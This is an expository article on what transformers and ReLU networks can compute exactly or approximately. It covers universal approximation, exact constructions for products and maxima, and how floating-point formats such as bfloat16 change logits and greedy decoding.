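# What matrix multiplication and floating-point arithmetic can compute, and which questions language models can only approximate

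## What a language model computes, and what it means to represent a function

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and gives a score to every short piece of text that could come next. Almost all of its arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The program applies a few simple functions between the multiplications, and the computer rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. People ask these programs questions with exactly one right answer, such as what the product of two numbers is or how many times a letter appears in a word. It isn't obvious that rounded arithmetic of this kind can answer them. Researchers who study the "expressive power" of these models ask which functions they can compute exactly, which they can only approximate, and which they cannot compute at all. The answers depend on how many digits the computer keeps, how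 long the input may grow, and whether the program may write out intermediate steps.

### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes it step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. It then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The model passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers, keeping one vector per token throughout.

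Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score how much position 5 takes from position 2, it multiplies the query of 5 by the key of 2, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns position 5's scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Position 5 then receives the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. In a model that writes text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

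The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector), then an activation function, then a second affine map. An activation function is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, the standard example being ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention and the feed-forward part each add their result to their input vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out layer normalization, which real models use to rescale vectors, and warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models it.

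The forward pass ends with one more affine map after the last layer, which turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the highest logit. Otherwise, it converts the logits into probabilities and samples a token from them. It appends the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass, so any intermediate text the model writes, called its chain of thought, becomes input for later passes.

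The entries of the matrices and of the fixed vectors are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards.

### One small layer in numbers

Suppose a model must decide whether adding two digits produces a carry, and the text is "7 8". Each token has a vector with three slots, for the digit, the sum and the carry, so the two vectors start as (7, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 0). If the matrix that produces the queries is zero, every attention score is 0, and softmax gives the two positions a weight of ½ each. If the value at each position is its digit, the second position receives ½ × 7 + ½ × 8 = 7.5. The output matrix doubles this and puts it in the sum slot. Adding the result to the second token's vector gives (8, 15, 0).

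The feed-forward part computes two numbers from the sum, 15 − 9 = 6 and 15 − 10 = 5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second affine map takes their difference, 6 − 5 = 1, and puts it in the carry slot, which gives (8, 15, 1). For the text "2 3" the sum is 5, so both numbers are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the carry is 0. If c is the carry, a final affine map can give the token "yes" the logit 4c − 2 and the token "no" the logit 2 − 4c. For 7 and 8, the logits are 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no".

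The layer is right for all 100 pairs of digits, because after ReLU both numbers are zero for sums up to 9 and differ by exactly 1 for sums of 10 or more. Without ReLU the layer would fail, because the two affine maps would merge into one, whose output changes at a constant rate as the sum grows. If that output is 0 for sums of 0 and 9, it is also 0 for a sum of 10.

### Representing, approximating, learning

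A network exactly represents a function if it gives the required output, with no error, for every allowed input. The carry layer does this for digits. It returns 0.5 for a sum of 9.5, which is not a valid carry, but this doesn't count as an error because no two digits add up to 9.5.

A network approximates a function if its output is within a chosen error of the required output for every allowed input. Whether it can also represent the function exactly can depend on which inputs are allowed. For example, a network built from affine maps and ReLU has a graph made of straight pieces, so it cannot match x² exactly everywhere between 0 and 9. With more pieces it can come as close as desired, and universal approximation theorems extend this result to every continuous function on a bounded region. If the only allowed inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, the network can represent squaring exactly,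 because a graph of straight pieces can pass through all ten points.

Both notions concern only whether suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the error on a set of examples, and the definitions don't guarantee that it will reach the 9 and the 10 of the carry layer.

### How a computer stores the numbers

Computers hold these weights and vectors as floating-point numbers. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, write such a number as a sign, a binary significand 1.m₁m₂…mₚ, and a power of two. For example, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2², with the significand in binary. A format stores the p digits after the leading 1. The range of exponents determines how large and how small the numbers can get, and p determines how closely they are spaced. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹,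 neighbouring numbers are 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two.

Carson and Chen (2025) tabulate the common formats in *pychop*, a software package that imitates low-precision arithmetic. The ranges of the two 8-bit formats come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), the proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel that specified them.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits (p) | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap just above 1 |
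|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 |

Bfloat16 is float32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it keeps the range but loses precision, while float16 has more precision than bfloat16 but a narrower range. The largest number in E4M3 would be 240 under the usual conventions, but its designers raised the limit to 448 by giving up the code for infinity and nearly all the codes for "not a number". Implementations differ in how they handle numbers beyond that limit. Vasilev (2026), in *Golden Ruler*, a catalogue of number formats, found that 1,000 becomes 448 under AMD's convention and "not a number" in Google's JAX library. The industry specification permits both.

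Most exact results of an addition or multiplication fall between two numbers that the format can hold. According to *Half precision wave simulation* (2023), the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the computer to round as if it had calculated the exact result first. The computer usually rounds to the nearest available number, and when two are equally near, it chooses the one whose last binary digit is 0.

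In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Between 256 and 512, representable numbers are 2⁸⁻⁷ = 2 apart, so the format holds 256 and 258 but not 257. The exact sum is halfway between those two, and a tie rounds to the number whose last bit is 0. In binary, 256 is 1.0000000 × 2⁸ and 258 is 1.0000001 × 2⁸, so the result is 256. A counter that adds 1 at a time in bfloat16 therefore reaches 256 and stays there.

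The order of additions also affects the result. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel units, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) explains that the software picks the order according to the shape of the matrices. Processing a prompt together with others can change those shapes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits.

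Hardware softens some of this. Micikevicius and colleagues describe it as common practice for chips to take 16-bit inputs and add up matrix products in float32. But the weights remain in the small format, and that alone can break a network. Adapt the carry layer to three-digit numbers, so that it subtracts 999 and 1,000 in place of 9 and 10. Bfloat16 holds only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024, so 999 becomes 1,000 in storage. Both branches of the layer now subtract the same number, and their difference is 0 for every input. The layer never signals a carry, however precise the arithmetic that follows. In float16, which holds every whole number up to 2,048, the same layer works perfectly. Nor does the failure prove that bfloat16 networks cannot detect such a carry, since one could process the numbers digit by digit. (Rounding is itself a nonlinear step, and some constructions put it to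 use as one.)

### Why rounded arithmetic can still give exact answers

After a forward pass, greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so small errors in the logits usually don't change the choice. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, and errors smaller than half the margin can never change the token. Suppose the tokens "4", "5" and "7" have the logits 21.5, 20.25 and 14. The margin is 1.25, so errors smaller than 0.625 are safe. If no logit is off by more than 0.5, for example, the worst case leaves "4" at 21 and "5" at 20.75, and the program still picks "4", as it would with perfect arithmetic.

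Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, leaving ties aside, the choice changes if and only if some rival's error exceeds the leader's error by more than the original gap between their logits. The half-margin rule, that the choice cannot change if every error is smaller than half the margin, follows because two errors can differ by at most twice the size of the larger one. The rule is stricter than necessary, because adding 3 to every logit violates it when the margin is below 6 but leaves the choice unchanged.

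Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured margins at 18,689 positions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model running in bfloat16. The median was 3.12, but at 8.1% of positions the margin was 0.25 or less. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a margin of 0.25 is two steps in that range. Khan and R also ran the model along several routes that would agree in exact arithmetic but round differently. In 296 cases a route's text departed from the reference text, and each time the first differing token had a margin of 0.375 or less, so rounding decided only near-ties. How common near-ties are in much larger models can't be determined from these measurements.

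As a format stores more digits, the range of margins in which rounding can change the token choice shrinks at a predictable rate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 token choices of another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each text processed alone and then in a group of 32. Grouping changed 320 choices in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. The smallest nonzero change in the margin was 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32. These factors are 2³ and 2¹³, and their exponents are the differences between the 7, 10 and 23 binary digits that the three formats store.

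A large enough margin ensures only that the network chooses the same token it would choose in exact arithmetic, and that token may be wrong. An answer several tokens long needs a large enough margin at each token, because a changed token becomes part of the next input. A network that must output a quantity, such as a probability correct to six decimal places, has no margin to absorb its errors.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

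When a model gets a question wrong, there may be no setting of its weights that computes the function, or training may not have found one that does. Rounding may also cause errors in a setting that works in exact arithmetic, or the necessary information may be missing from both the input and the training data. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical analysis of all of these except rounding.

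Kalai and colleagues use the trigram model as an example of a model that no setting of the weights can make correct. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both, so a trigram model must make the same prediction for both, and its error rate on the pair is at least one half whatever its weights. They also mention, as a separate case, questions that are too hard for any practical computer, such as breaking a good cipher.

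"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses letter counting as an example of models that are expressive enough but a poor fit. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing first, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The paper concludes that R1 is the better model for the task, assuming similar training data. But the input consists of tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letters, and R1 also had many more forward passes to work with, so the example doesn't separate the effects of training, input format and extra computation.

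A model sometimes lacks the information a question requires. For example, no pattern determines a person's birthday, so a model can get the date only from its training data or the prompt. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but adding layers or numerical precision does not supply the date.

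Some of these causes are easy to tell apart by experiment. One can run the same weights in float32, or put the missing fact into the prompt, and see whether the answer changes. It is much harder to tell whether no weights can compute a function or training failed to find them. One working example proves that such weights exist, but even many failed training runs don't prove that they don't.

### What to ask of each kind of evidence

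Theorems about exact real numbers show whether suitable weights exist, but a construction may need an enormous network or numbers with more digits than any chip keeps. Theorems that include rounding avoid the precision problem for a stated format, but their arithmetic may still differ from that of real hardware, for instance in the order of additions.

Complexity theorists compare transformers with idealized circuits as the input grows without limit. Many of their results assume logarithmic precision, meaning that the bits per number grow with the logarithm of the input length. A real floating-point format keeps the same precision p for a short question and for a whole book. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting such formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central open challenge.

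A hand-built network, such as the carry layer, proves that suitable weights exist, but gives no reason to expect that training would find them. Training experiments test whether it does, but only for the sizes, data and methods tried, and a success is stronger evidence if the network also handles inputs longer than those it trained on. Researchers who inspect trained models look for the method that training produced, and test their account by altering the supposed mechanism and checking whether the answer changes as they predicted. Measurements on models in use count the errors people encounter, but all four causes are mixed together, so researchers need controls such as the float32 rerun before they can attribute errors to the arithmetic.

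## Theorems that assume exact real numbers

The oldest results about what neural networks can compute treat every weight and intermediate result as an exact real number, with no limit on its digits. Computers can't do this, but the assumption lets mathematicians study a network's structure without accounting for rounding.

### Affine maps alone cannot compute exclusive-or

The carry layer of the previous section needs ReLU because its two affine maps would otherwise merge into one. The same thing happens to a stack of any height. If one layer computes A₁x + b₁ and the next multiplies the result by A₂ and adds b₂, the output is

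A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)x + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

The two layers are equivalent to one layer with matrix A₂A₁ and vector A₂b₁ + b₂. Repeating this step reduces a hundred layers to one.

A single affine map cannot compute even exclusive-or, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. An affine map of two inputs has the form ax + by + c. Its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But exclusive-or requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2.

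The four outputs can't all be less than ½ away from the right answers either, because the first total would then be below 1 and the second above 1, although the two are equal. Reading the output as "yes" whenever it exceeds some cutoff doesn't help, because two outputs above the cutoff cannot have the same total as two outputs at or below it.

Two ReLUs solve the problem:

ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

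If both inputs are 0, both terms are 0. If exactly one input is 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is 1. If both are 1, the result is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. (The collapse of affine maps holds only in exact arithmetic, as the next section explains.)

### What universal approximation means

An affine map followed by an activation function is a hidden layer. Each number that the layer produces comes from one unit, and the layer's width is its number of units. The exclusive-or network has one hidden layer of width 2. In general, a network with one hidden layer of N units computes

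c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is the list of inputs, σ is the activation function, and the c's, w's and b's are weights.

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function if σ is S-shaped, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues worked out which activation functions have this property, and a continuous σ has it exactly when it is not a polynomial. With such a σ, for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every ε > 0, there are a width N and weights for which the network's output differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x of the region.

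Polynomials fail because adding them together never raises their degree. If σ squares its input, any weighted sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most two, however many units there are. No such polynomial approximates |x| with an error below ⅛ everywhere between −1 and 1.

For ReLU and a single input, the proof adds up bumps. The combination

(ReLU(x − a + h) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h)) / h

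is a tent. It is 0 up to a − h, rises to 1 at a, falls back to 0 at a + h and stays there. Put one tent at every point of a grid with spacing h, multiply each tent by the value of f at its peak, and add them. Between two neighbouring grid points only two tents are above 0, and their heights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of f at those two points. Because f is continuous on a closed, bounded interval, some spacing h is so small that f changes by less than ε over any distance h. Both values in the average are then within ε of f(x), and so is the average.

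With several inputs, the proof needs one more step. By a classical theorem, sums of waves of the form cos(w·x + b) can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region. Each wave depends on the inputs only through the single number w·x, so tents in w·x can approximate it. All the tents together still form one hidden layer, though a very wide one.

### What the conditions leave out

The theorem requires a continuous target, meaning one without jumps. Suppose the output should be 0 below 1,000 and 1 from 1,000 on. A ReLU network gives nearly equal outputs just below and just above the jump, so somewhere near it the network is wrong by about ½, whatever its width. This matters less for questions in text, because their inputs are separate points. If the only allowed inputs are whole numbers, the network can rise from 0 to 1 between 999 and 1,000, as the carry layer does between 9 and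 10. Similarly, there are only finitely many texts up to a fixed length written with a fixed list of tokens, and a continuous function can take any required value at each of them.

The approximation also holds only inside the chosen region. A network that equals x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and is straight in between is never off by more than 0.25 in that range. Its last piece runs from 81 at x = 9 to 100 at x = 10, and since the network has no more corners, it continues along that line. At x = 20 it gives 290 instead of 400, and at x = 100 it gives 1,810 instead of 10,000. More units can extend the accurate range, but any ReLU network has finitely many corners, so it eventually follows a straight line, and x² moves away from every straight line without limit.

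The theorem does not limit the network's width. A grid with 11 points per input has 121 points for two inputs and about 26 billion for ten. The number of possible texts grows even faster, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. For any question about ten-token texts, easy or hard, some enormous network gives the right answer for every text, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

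The theorem also gives no way to find the weights. The tent construction uses the value of f at every grid point, so writing down the weights requires already knowing those values.

### The price of accuracy: squaring a number

The number of units needed to approximate x² between 0 and 1 to a given accuracy depends heavily on depth. A network with one input and one hidden layer has at most one corner per unit. Over a stretch of length h, even the best straight line misses x² by h²/8 somewhere. An error of 2⁻²², about 0.00000024, therefore takes at least 724 units in a single hidden layer.

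Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, reached the same accuracy with ten levels of three units each. His building block is a single tooth, a function g that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLUs produce it:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Feeding g's output back into g gives two teeth, because the output sweeps from 0 to 1 and back while x goes from 0 to 1 once. Every further application doubles the number of teeth. Call the result of s applications g_s. The approximation with m levels is

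f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ.

The teeth fit because the second derivative of x² is constant. The approximation starts as the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is too high by ¼ at the midpoint. Subtracting a tooth of height ¼ makes it exact there and leaves two straight pieces, each too high by 1/16 at its own midpoint. The next level subtracts a tooth of height 1/16 from each piece. After m levels the approximation has 2ᵐ pieces, equals x² wherever pieces meet, and has a largest error of 2⁻²ᵐ⁻².

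The steps for x = 0.3, where the right answer is 0.09, look like this:

| Level s | g_s(0.3) | Amount subtracted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.09375 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.003125 | 0.090625 |

With m = 4, the error is at most 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098, and at 0.3 it is 0.000625. With m = 10, the error is at most 2⁻²², and the result at 0.3 is about 0.09000015.

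Each new level adds three units and divides the error bound by four, so the size of the network grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Yarotsky also proved that if the number of layers is fixed, approximating any smooth function that isn't a straight line requires the number of units to grow at least as fast as a power of 1/ε, which is faster than the logarithm. With one hidden layer that power is ½, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many units.

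### From squares to products

A network that approximates squaring can also approximate multiplication, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). The product takes three copies of the squaring network and a final affine map. The network first divides the inputs by a constant so that they fit between 0 and 1, then multiplies the output by the square of that constant, which magnifies any error. For inputs of magnitude at most M, Yarotsky's network reaches error ε with depth and number of units that grow with the logarithms of M and 1/ε.

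The construction can multiply whole numbers exactly, because f_m is exact at every multiple of 1/2ᵐ, and dividing a whole number up to 2ᵐ by 2ᵐ gives such a multiple. To multiply 3 by 5, we use three levels and divide both numbers by 8. The scaled inputs are 3/8 and 5/8, and their sum is 8/8. f₃ gives the exact squares (8/8)² = 1, (3/8)² = 9/64 and (5/8)² = 25/64. Half of 1 − 9/64 − 25/64 is 15/64, and multiplying by 64 gives 15.

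The same construction covers all products of three-digit numbers. The sum of two such numbers is at most 1,998, which is below 2¹¹ = 2,048, so 11 levels are enough, and the three copies use 99 units. Ten-digit factors need 35 levels and 315 units. No single ReLU network handles factors of every length, because x² eventually outgrows any straight line. The smallest correction also shrinks by a factor of four with each level, which is harmless only if the arithmetic is exact. This network receives each factor as a single quantity, while a language model reads and writes numbers as tokens.

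### How size grows with the number of inputs

Squaring and multiplying are unusually cheap. To see what an arbitrary function costs, Yarotsky considered all functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and derivatives up to order r have a size of at most 1. He found one network design that can approximate every one of them with error ε, given the right weights. Its number of units and weights is at most about

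(1/ε)^(d/r) × ln(1/ε),

multiplied by a constant that depends on d and r. Take an error of 0.01 and functions with one bounded derivative. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the formula gives 10⁴ for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. Smoother functions are cheaper: for ten inputs and ten bounded derivatives it gives only 100.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Any single ReLU design that can fit the whole class must have size at least about (1/ε)^(d/(2r)), which in the ten-input example is 10¹⁰ instead of 10²⁰. According to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019), Yarotsky proved in 2018 that very deep networks come close to this limit. If the change in output is at most proportional to the change in input, a network with W weights can reduce the error to about W^(−2/d). Halving the error then takes 2^(d/2) times as many weights,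 which is 32 times for ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ times for a hundred.

These figures are for the hardest functions in a very large class. Some functions of a hundred inputs, such as the maximum, are easy to compute.

### Functions that ReLU networks represent exactly

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. It divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat borders, applies one affine map in each region, and has no jumps at the borders. Raman Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that, conversely, ReLU networks can represent every such function exactly at every real input. They built on a 2005 theorem by Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the largest of n + 1 affine functions. ReLU networks can compute the largest of several numbers exactly, so they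 can also compute these sums.

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers with one hidden layer, because max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), and the layer can pass x along as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For more numbers, the network can take the maximum of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat, which uses log₂ n hidden layers for n numbers, rounded up. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu proved in 2017 that one hidden layer is not enough for three numbers. Christoph Hertrich and colleagues then conjectured that this method always uses the fewest possible layers. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks whose weights are all integers.

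In general it does not. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found the largest of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. Their formula is

½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

and each of the nine terms is a maximum that takes two hidden layers. P₁, for instance, is the larger of max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄). When x₁ is the largest number, P₁ equals 2x₁, and the other eight terms cancel in pairs: P₂ equals R₂₃, P₃ equals R₁₃, P₄ equals R₁₄ and Q equals R₂₄. Half of 2x₁ remains. If x₅ is the largest, every term equals 2x₅, and five plus signs against four minus signs leave one of them. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. A tournament only ever compares numbers, while this network also subtracts, and the subtraction saves the layer. By nesting the formula, Bakaev and colleagues reduced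 the depth for n numbers to log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one.

In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues showed in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of twelve numbers exactly. They fixed a large family of two-layer building blocks and used a computer to find, with exact fractions, a weighted sum of blocks that equals the maximum. For twelve numbers they considered about 12 million blocks, and the solution uses 16,536 of them. They conjectured that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs.

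In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, has an exact ReLU network with two hidden layers. One hidden layer is not enough, because even the maximum of three numbers needs two. Their argument translates functions into shapes. The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, the maximum of four to a tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. One hidden layer can make slanted boxes, and a second can make pyramids with such boxes as their bases. They showed how to add and subtract these pyramids until only the wanted shape is left, apart from flatter pieces that correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which they handle by repeating the argument. They gave two proofs,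 and an AI system translated one of them into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### What shallow networks cost

The theorem limits a network's depth but not its width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-layer network for finding the largest of N numbers. For ten numbers, that network has 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament network for ten numbers uses four hidden layers and 31 units in all.

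The best two-layer networks may be far smaller. For six numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives 315,872 units in the second layer, but Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, built a network with 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second. It places the six numbers at the corners of a hexagon and compares numbers one or two corners apart. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that with two hidden layers the width must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, which is the rate at which Zimmermann's first layer grows. Nobody has found a lower bound for the second layer that grows with the number of inputs, so it is unknown how large a two-layer network must be.

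Language models have dozens of layers, so they don't need to limit depth in this way. Many also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Their networks are therefore not piecewise linear, and these exact results don't apply to them directly, although Leshno's theorem does cover their activation functions.

### Weights that no computer can store

The two-layer networks also depend on which fractions are allowed as weights. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, 2025) proves that a network whose weights are decimal fractions, such as 0.5 or 0.37, needs at least log₃ n hidden layers, rounded up, to find the largest of n numbers. The logarithm has base 3 because the denominators of decimal fractions are powers of 10, and 3 is the smallest prime that does not divide 10.

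Every finite floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so it is also a decimal fraction, and the bound applies to any weights that a computer can store in these formats. The five-number formula of Bakaev and colleagues divides only by two, and so does their deeper network for n numbers, which comes within one layer of the bound. For 1,000 numbers, the results add up as follows:

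| Weights | Hidden layers needed for n numbers | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | log₂ n, rounded up | 10 |
| Decimal fractions, including all floating-point numbers | between log₃ n, rounded up, and log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one | 7 or 8 |
| Any fractions | 2 for every n from 3 on | 2 |

To compute the maximum of n numbers exactly with only two layers, a network needs weights that divide by every prime number up to about the square root of n, as Brunck and colleagues point out. For 1,000 numbers, these are the primes from 2 to 31, whose product is about 200 billion. A computer can store ⅓ only approximately, so a stored version of such a network only approximates the maximum.

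For small n, researchers are still working out which fractions are necessary. Myrisiotis's network for the maximum of six numbers has weights that are multiples of ⅙. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) showed that the factor of 3 in that denominator is avoidable, because two hidden layers with whole-number weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, and halving the result gives the maximum. For seven numbers, Cheng found such a network for six times the maximum and proved that the smallest possible multiple is either two or six. If it is two, floating-point weights are enough to compute the maximum of seven numbers with two hidden layers. They are not enough for ten or more numbers, because log₃ 10 is slightly above 2.

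### Transformers

Chulhee Yun and colleagues extended universal approximation from feed-forward networks to transformers in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2020). They considered functions that turn a sequence of n vectors into another sequence of n vectors, with n fixed and the inputs in a bounded region. They proved that for every continuous function of this kind and every ε > 0, some transformer approximates the function with an error below ε.

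If a transformer has no vectors marking each token's position, and every position can read every other, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. Such a transformer gives "dog" the same output vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Yun and colleagues proved that transformers without position vectors can approximate every continuous function that has this symmetry, and that adding position vectors extends the result to all continuous functions on the region.

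The construction works much like a lookup table. The first layers move each vector to the nearest point of a grid. Attention then gives each position a code that depends on the whole sequence, and the last layers replace each code with the required output. Inputs near the border between two grid cells can come out wrong, so the theorem bounds the average error over the region, not the worst-case error.

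The table is large. With ten grid cells per entry, a sequence of four vectors with two entries each has 10⁸ possible grid positions, and the number of layers in the construction grows in proportion to that count. The proof also allows the network to depend on the sequence length n, so longer sequences may get more layers, whereas a language model has to use the same layers for short and long questions.

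## Theorems that include floating-point rounding

The proofs in the previous section assume that every sum and product is exact. On a chip, each operation rounds its result, which can break constructions that work in exact arithmetic. But a floating-point format holds only finitely many numbers, so a network has only finitely many inputs to get right, and it can match a target exactly at all of them. Since 2024 a group of researchers, mostly at South Korean universities, has worked out when this is possible.

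### Where the exact proofs break

Four ReLUs give the smaller of two numbers:

min(x, y) = ½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

The first two terms together equal x + y. The last two subtract the distance between x and y, which leaves twice the smaller number.

Suppose x = 1 and y = 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻⁷ apart, so 1 + 2⁻⁹ rounds to 1. Just below 1, they are 2⁻⁸ apart, so 1 − 2⁻⁹ lies halfway between two numbers, and that tie also rounds to 1. The network therefore computes ½(1 − 0 − 1 − 0) = 0, but the right answer is 2⁻⁹, which bfloat16 can represent exactly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, point out that an earlier proof for networks with exact arithmetic relies on this subnetwork.

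Steps fail as well. On whole numbers, ReLU(x − 127) − ReLU(x − 128) should be 0 up to 127 and 1 from 128 on, like the carry layer with a higher threshold. Bfloat16 stores both 127 and 128 exactly, and the network is right for every whole number up to 382 that bfloat16 can store. At 384 the first difference is 257, which rounds to 256, and the second is 256, so the output is 0. At 386 the first difference is 259, which rounds to 260, and the second is 258, so the output is 2. The output keeps alternating between 0 and 2 until 510, and from 512 on it is always 0. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, worked out this behaviour for any number of stored digits.

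Some proofs also multiply by a constant that must grow as the permitted error shrinks. Every floating-point format has a largest finite number, and a product beyond it overflows.

### Why a finite format allows exact answers

Bfloat16 has 65,279 finite numbers, 32,513 of them from −1 to 1, inclusive, so a network that reads one bfloat16 number has a finite list of inputs. It can't output a number that the format doesn't contain, such as ⅓, so its target has to be a rounded function. The best possible output is the nearest number in the format, and a theorem can state that a network outputs that number at every input.

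Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that ReLU networks can do this. Their construction has one detector for each possible input, which outputs 1 if the network receives that input and 0 otherwise. The final affine map multiplies each detector's output by the required answer for that input and adds the results. Only one term differs from 0, and adding 0 causes no rounding error, so the sum is exact.

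The detectors are built from two-ReLU steps, which give wrong results far from their thresholds. One more layer fixes this by first moving each step's input close to the threshold, without changing which side it is on, so that the step is applied where it is correct. For n pairs of input and answer, with d numbers in each input, the network has four affine maps and about 20dn + 5n weights. The number of weights grows in proportion to n, as in exact arithmetic.

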